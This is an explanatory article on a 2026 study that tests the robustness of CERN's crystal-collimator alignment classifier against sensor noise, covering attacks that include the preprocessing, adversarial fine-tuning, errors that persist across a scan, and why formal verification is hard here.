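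Ignoring changes in timing can also be a mistake. If a valve opens three steps late, the delay may be the fault the detector is supposed to find. A detector that treats the late signal as equivalent to the normal one would miss the fault, and a DTW certificate could guarantee that both signals get the same output.

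## Noise tests on a beam-alignment classifier at CERN

A search for adversarial examples can be useful even when nobody wants to fool the classifier. If a thorough search finds no change within the normal range of sensor noise that causes an error, ordinary noise is unlikely to cause one. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search on a network that helps align equipment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator.

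### Finding the right angle

Some particles in the LHC's beams stray from the core and form a halo, which can damage the machine or heat its superconducting magnets until they stop superconducting. Crystal collimators, in operation since 2023, use a bent crystal to steer this halo into an absorber. The steering, called channelling, works only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate the crystal slowly and watch two radiation monitors. At the right angle, losses near the crystal fall because the particles follow the crystal's planes instead of hitting its atoms, and losses near the absorber rise sharply.

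The network reads both signals and assigns each stretch of the scan to one of three classes. "Channelling" means the stretch contains the correct angle, and "no channelling" means it does not. "Partial well" means the crystal has lined up with a different set of planes, which produces a similar dip in the losses but traps fewer particles.

In *Characterization, Control and Alignment of Crystal Collimators*, Ricci (2025) divided 1,689 examples into 1,393 for training the network and 296 for testing it. Experts had labelled the examples from hundreds of scans made between 2015 and 2022. Fink's team also tested the network on 296 examples, and it classified 93.9% of them correctly. That figure may be slightly too high. Ricci added recordings of the same scans from other monitors around the ring before dividing the examples at random, so some test examples may come from scans also used in training.

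If the network wrongly detects channelling, the operator may stop the scan early and leave the crystal at a poor angle. If it misses the right angle, the operator may have to repeat the scan, often more slowly. Running the LHC costs more than 100,000 Swiss francs an hour, so a repeat that takes half an hour costs more than 50,000 francs.

The operator confirms the network's choice before the crystal moves to its final position, so a person has a chance to catch an error. That safeguard may weaken as scans get faster. Ricci tried a scan at 50 times the usual speed, with 25 readings a second instead of one. The signal was so noisy that even an experienced operator would have struggled to read it, but the network gave channelling a probability of more than 80%. At that speed, scanning the crystal's full range would take less than seven minutes instead of five and a half hours. This was only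 one scan, but it shows why CERN might come to rely on the network when people cannot easily check it.

CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC* reports that an earlier version of the classifier, trained on fewer examples, found the correct angle during a test with lead ions.

### Noise that both monitors share

The two monitors have two main sources of noise. Fluctuations in the beam affect both at once, while the electronics that read out each monitor add noise of their own. Fink and colleagues gave each source a separate limit. The change to channel c at time t is

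δ(t, c) = s(c) · [ 0.10·u(t) + 0.02·v(t, c) ]

where s(c) is the channel's standard deviation within the stretch under test. The search can choose any values between −1 and 1 for u, which both channels share, and for v, which differs between them. The researchers based the limits of 0.10 and 0.02 on the noise in ordinary recordings and regarded them as a cautious upper bound.

The separate limits matter because good alignment shows up as a fall in one channel and a rise in the other. Shared noise moves both channels in the same direction, so only individual noise can push them apart, by at most 0.04 standard deviations. A single limit of 0.12 on every reading would allow the same total change in each channel but let them move apart by 0.24. The search could then erase the sign of alignment with noise that the monitors would be unlikely to produce.

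*MiniFool* (2025), an attack for testing classifiers in physics, balances progress towards the wrong label against a statistic that measures how probable the change is, given the experiment's known measurement errors. It sets no fixed limit on the change.

### Putting the preprocessing inside the attack

Before the signal reaches the network, software rescales each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using only the readings in the current stretch. Slow scans produce longer stretches than fast ones, so the software then adds zeros at the start until every input has 630 readings.

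Suppose one channel contains the readings 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so they become −1, −1, 1 and 1. With two zeros of padding, the network receives

(0, 0, −1, −1, 1, 1)

An ordinary attack on the network's input might raise every value by 0.1:

(0.1, 0.1, −0.9, −0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

No monitor could have produced this input. The first two values are padding, which the software always sets to zero, but here they are nonzero. The other four have a mean of 0.1, but the software always makes the mean 0. Resetting the padding and normalising again restores the original input.

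Normalising again hardly affects other changes. For example, if the attack turns the last four values into −0.9, −1.1, 1.1 and 0.9, their mean is still 0 and their standard deviation is about 1.005. An attack on the normalised input can produce both kinds of change, and the attack software cannot distinguish the real ones from the rest. Fink and colleagues proved that any limit on the size of the changes, however small, allows some inputs that no raw signal could produce.

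Their solution was to add the preprocessing to the network as an extra layer and search for noise in the raw signal:

1. PGD proposes values for u and v.
2. The extra layer converts them into noise within the limits and adds it to the raw signal.
3. The layer normalises the noisy signal, using its new mean and standard deviation, and keeps the padding at zero.
4. The network classifies the result, and PGD follows the gradient back through all of these steps to find better values for u and v.

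The only constraint on the search is that u and v stay between −1 and 1, so standard attack software can run it without modification.

Earlier researchers had also adapted attacks to preprocessing. *FAdeML* (2018) found that noise filters stopped most standard attacks on a traffic-sign classifier, but that an attack could still succeed if the attacker included the filter in the search for a perturbation. Ono and colleagues penalised frequencies that a heart monitor removes, so that their attack would survive the monitor's filtering.

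### Apparent and real errors

Fink and colleagues ran PGD in two widely used programs, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They recorded the robust accuracy each program calculated, then passed every altered signal through the real preprocessing and counted only those that still changed the label. The table shows both figures in percent.

| Noise allowed | Preprocessing included in the search | Program | Program's figure | After the check |
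|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and individual | All of it | Foolbox | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Shared and individual | All of it | ART | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Shared and individual | Original mean and standard deviation kept | ART | 77.7 | 86.8 |
| Shared and individual | Padding left open to change | ART | 71.6 | 91.9 |
| Plain limit of 0.12 | Padding protected, signal normalised again | Foolbox | 66.9 | 66.9 |
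| Plain limit of 0.12 | None | Foolbox | 9.5 | 76.7 |

In the last row, the attack seemed to succeed on 268 of the 296 test examples, but the check confirmed only 69 of those successes. Anyone relying on the program's own figure would have concluded that slight noise makes the network almost useless.

Checking the results of an unrealistic search afterwards removes the false successes, but it cannot recover real ones that the search missed while testing impossible signals. When ART could change the padding, the network therefore looked too fragile before the check and too robust after it. Robust accuracy after the check was 91.9%, eight percentage points higher than when the search included all of the preprocessing.

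The two rows with a plain limit have lower checked figures than the 79.4% for shared and individual noise. If the check had enforced the separate noise limits, the plain search would have found valid errors that the main search missed, and the true robust accuracy would be no higher than 66.9%. More likely, the check was looser. Fink and colleagues mention the padding and the total limit for each channel when describing it, so it may have accepted noise that pushed the channels too far apart.

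### When the search finds nothing

A search can fail even when a harmful noise pattern exists. With the same PGD settings and noise limits, ART failed to break at least 13 examples that Foolbox broke. Another attack, or a longer run of PGD, might break more. The 79.4% is therefore an upper bound on the share of examples that withstand every noise pattern within the limits.

Fink and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of examples whose predicted label stays the same under attack, so an example that the network already gets wrong can count as robust. The network misclassified 18 of the 296 examples without any noise, so the share it classifies correctly under attack could be up to six percentage points lower than the robust accuracy.

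But robust accuracy is a poor guide to how often noise will cause errors in operation. In a full-length input, the search sets 1,890 values, 630 for the shared noise and 1,260 for the individual noise, and chooses them together to do as much damage as possible. Each reading in an adversarial example may be plausible on its own, but the complete pattern would almost never occur by chance. The researchers do not report how the network performs under random noise of the same size. Adding recorded monitor noise to the test examples many times would give a better estimate of the everyday error rate, while the worst-case search is better at finding weaknesses that such a test might miss.

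### Fine-tuning

Fink and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the finished network instead of a new one, using PGD examples generated during training. They found that this worked better than adversarial training from the start, but did not publish the comparison. The table shows accuracy in percent at three noise levels, with the search covering all the preprocessing.

| Limit on shared noise | Limit on individual noise | Original network | Fine-tuned network | Gain in percentage points |
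|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | None added | 93.9 | 94.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 87.2 | 91.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 18.6 |

According to the paper's summary, fine-tuning improved robust accuracy "by up to 18.6%". This is in percentage points, as the table shows a rise from 39.2% to 57.8%, a relative increase of about 47%. That gain was at the highest noise level, twice what the researchers considered a cautious upper bound. At that bound, the gain was 6.8 points, or about 20 more examples.

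Fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 0.4 points. The researchers suggest that the noisy examples helped by adding variety to a small training set, but the gain amounts to one example out of 296 and could easily be chance.

The researchers also trained the network on the same kind of attack they used to test it. Even so, PGD changed the labels of about 14% of examples at the middle noise level. Fink and colleagues concluded that fully automatic alignment remains difficult.

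### Errors that last through a scan

During a scan, the network classifies a sliding window of recent readings. Each new reading replaces the oldest, so neighbouring windows are almost identical. The operator watches how the three probabilities change over time. A single wrong label looks like a brief glitch, but a long run of them can hide the correct angle.

Fink and colleagues call such a run an adversarial sequence. The noise must be consistent, so a reading altered in one window keeps its new value in every later window that contains it. A sequence is smooth if the probabilities change only slightly from one window to the next, as an operator would expect in a normal scan.

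Such runs are plausible because the network averages the responses of its sliding filters over the whole input, and moving the window by one reading changes that average very little. The mean and standard deviation used for normalisation also usually change only slightly.

The researchers tested the idea on one recorded scan that contained all three classes. They searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the probability of channelling in windows 190 to 205, using the same limits as their main test. The labels in this region changed smoothly from "channelling" to "partial well". At one reading per second, the 16 windows cover about 16 seconds. In a real scan, this error could make an operator reject the right angle and repeat the scan.

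One scan shows that lasting errors are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers did not try to produce the opposite error, a lasting false report of channelling, which could leave the crystal at a poor angle. They also did not look for the longest possible run of errors. Proving that a run must end would require showing that no allowed noise in the next reading could continue it. This is a smaller problem than testing a whole window, because only the newest reading in each channel can still change.

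Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, offer a guarantee for classifiers of this type, based on adding random noise to the input. It limits how far an attack can reduce average performance over a whole stream, however long the stream is. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, average performance can fall by at most

w · erf( ε / (2√2·σ) )

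where w is the number of readings in the window, ε is the average size of the change to a reading, and erf is the Gauss error function.

The guarantee weakens as the window grows. With 630 readings, the guaranteed performance is zero unless σ is about 250 times ε. If the average change is a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, the defender would have to add noise 25 times as large as that standard deviation, which would obscure the signal. An average also shows little about when errors occur. Sixteen wrong labels in a row barely affect the average over a long scan, even if they cover the only windows that matter.

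### Why there is no proof of robustness

The 2026 NASA Formal Methods Symposium accepted the study, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at NFM 2026*. Formal methods are techniques for proving that a system behaves correctly, but Fink and colleagues only estimated robustness by attacking the classifier. They said this was mainly because of the normalisation step.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no allowed change can alter the label. It starts with the range of values each reading can take, calculates a range for every quantity the classifier derives from the readings, and checks whether the right label always keeps the highest score. Calculating the exact ranges is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers therefore calculate wider ranges that are certain to contain the exact ones. If these are too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the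 problem into smaller cases and try again.

Most verifiers that split problems in this way were designed for networks built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Splitting ReLU at zero gives a straight line on each side, which is easy to analyse. CERN's network uses ReLU too, but the normalisation adds squares, a square root and a division, and splitting does not turn any of these into straight lines.

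The ranges can become too wide. Suppose the readings are 1, 1, 3 and 3, and each can move by up to 0.12. After normalisation, the last reading can take values between about 0.87 and 1.12. A simple verifier that treats every quantity separately calculates a range of 1.88 to 2.12 for the mean and 0.76 to 1.24 for the standard deviation. It then gives the normalised reading a range of 0.61 to 1.63, four times as wide as the true one. The extra width comes from combinations that no real signal could have, such as the largest distance from the mean together with the smallest standard deviation.

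*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes the same difficulty in language models, which normalise values inside the network. Without the division by the standard deviation, the models had much stronger provable guarantees and similar accuracy. CERN could try the same change, but its classifier might then become sensitive to the overall level of the losses, which can vary between scans.

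Better verifiers may help. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends case-splitting to functions such as multiplication and division. Its method chooses in advance the points where a split will narrow the ranges most. On one small network that used sine functions, it raised the share of test cases proved from 4% to 60%. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 international verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Other entrants support fewer functions, and one handles only ReLU networks. Fink and colleagues can export their network and its preprocessing in the competition's standard format, but they do not report trying α,β-CROWN on it. Even if the verifier supports every operation, the ranges it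 computes may still be too wide to prove anything useful.

A successful proof might also not apply exactly to the software in the control room. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of the operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such details of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Nobody designed CERN's network to do this, so rounding is probably a much smaller problem there than the normalisation.
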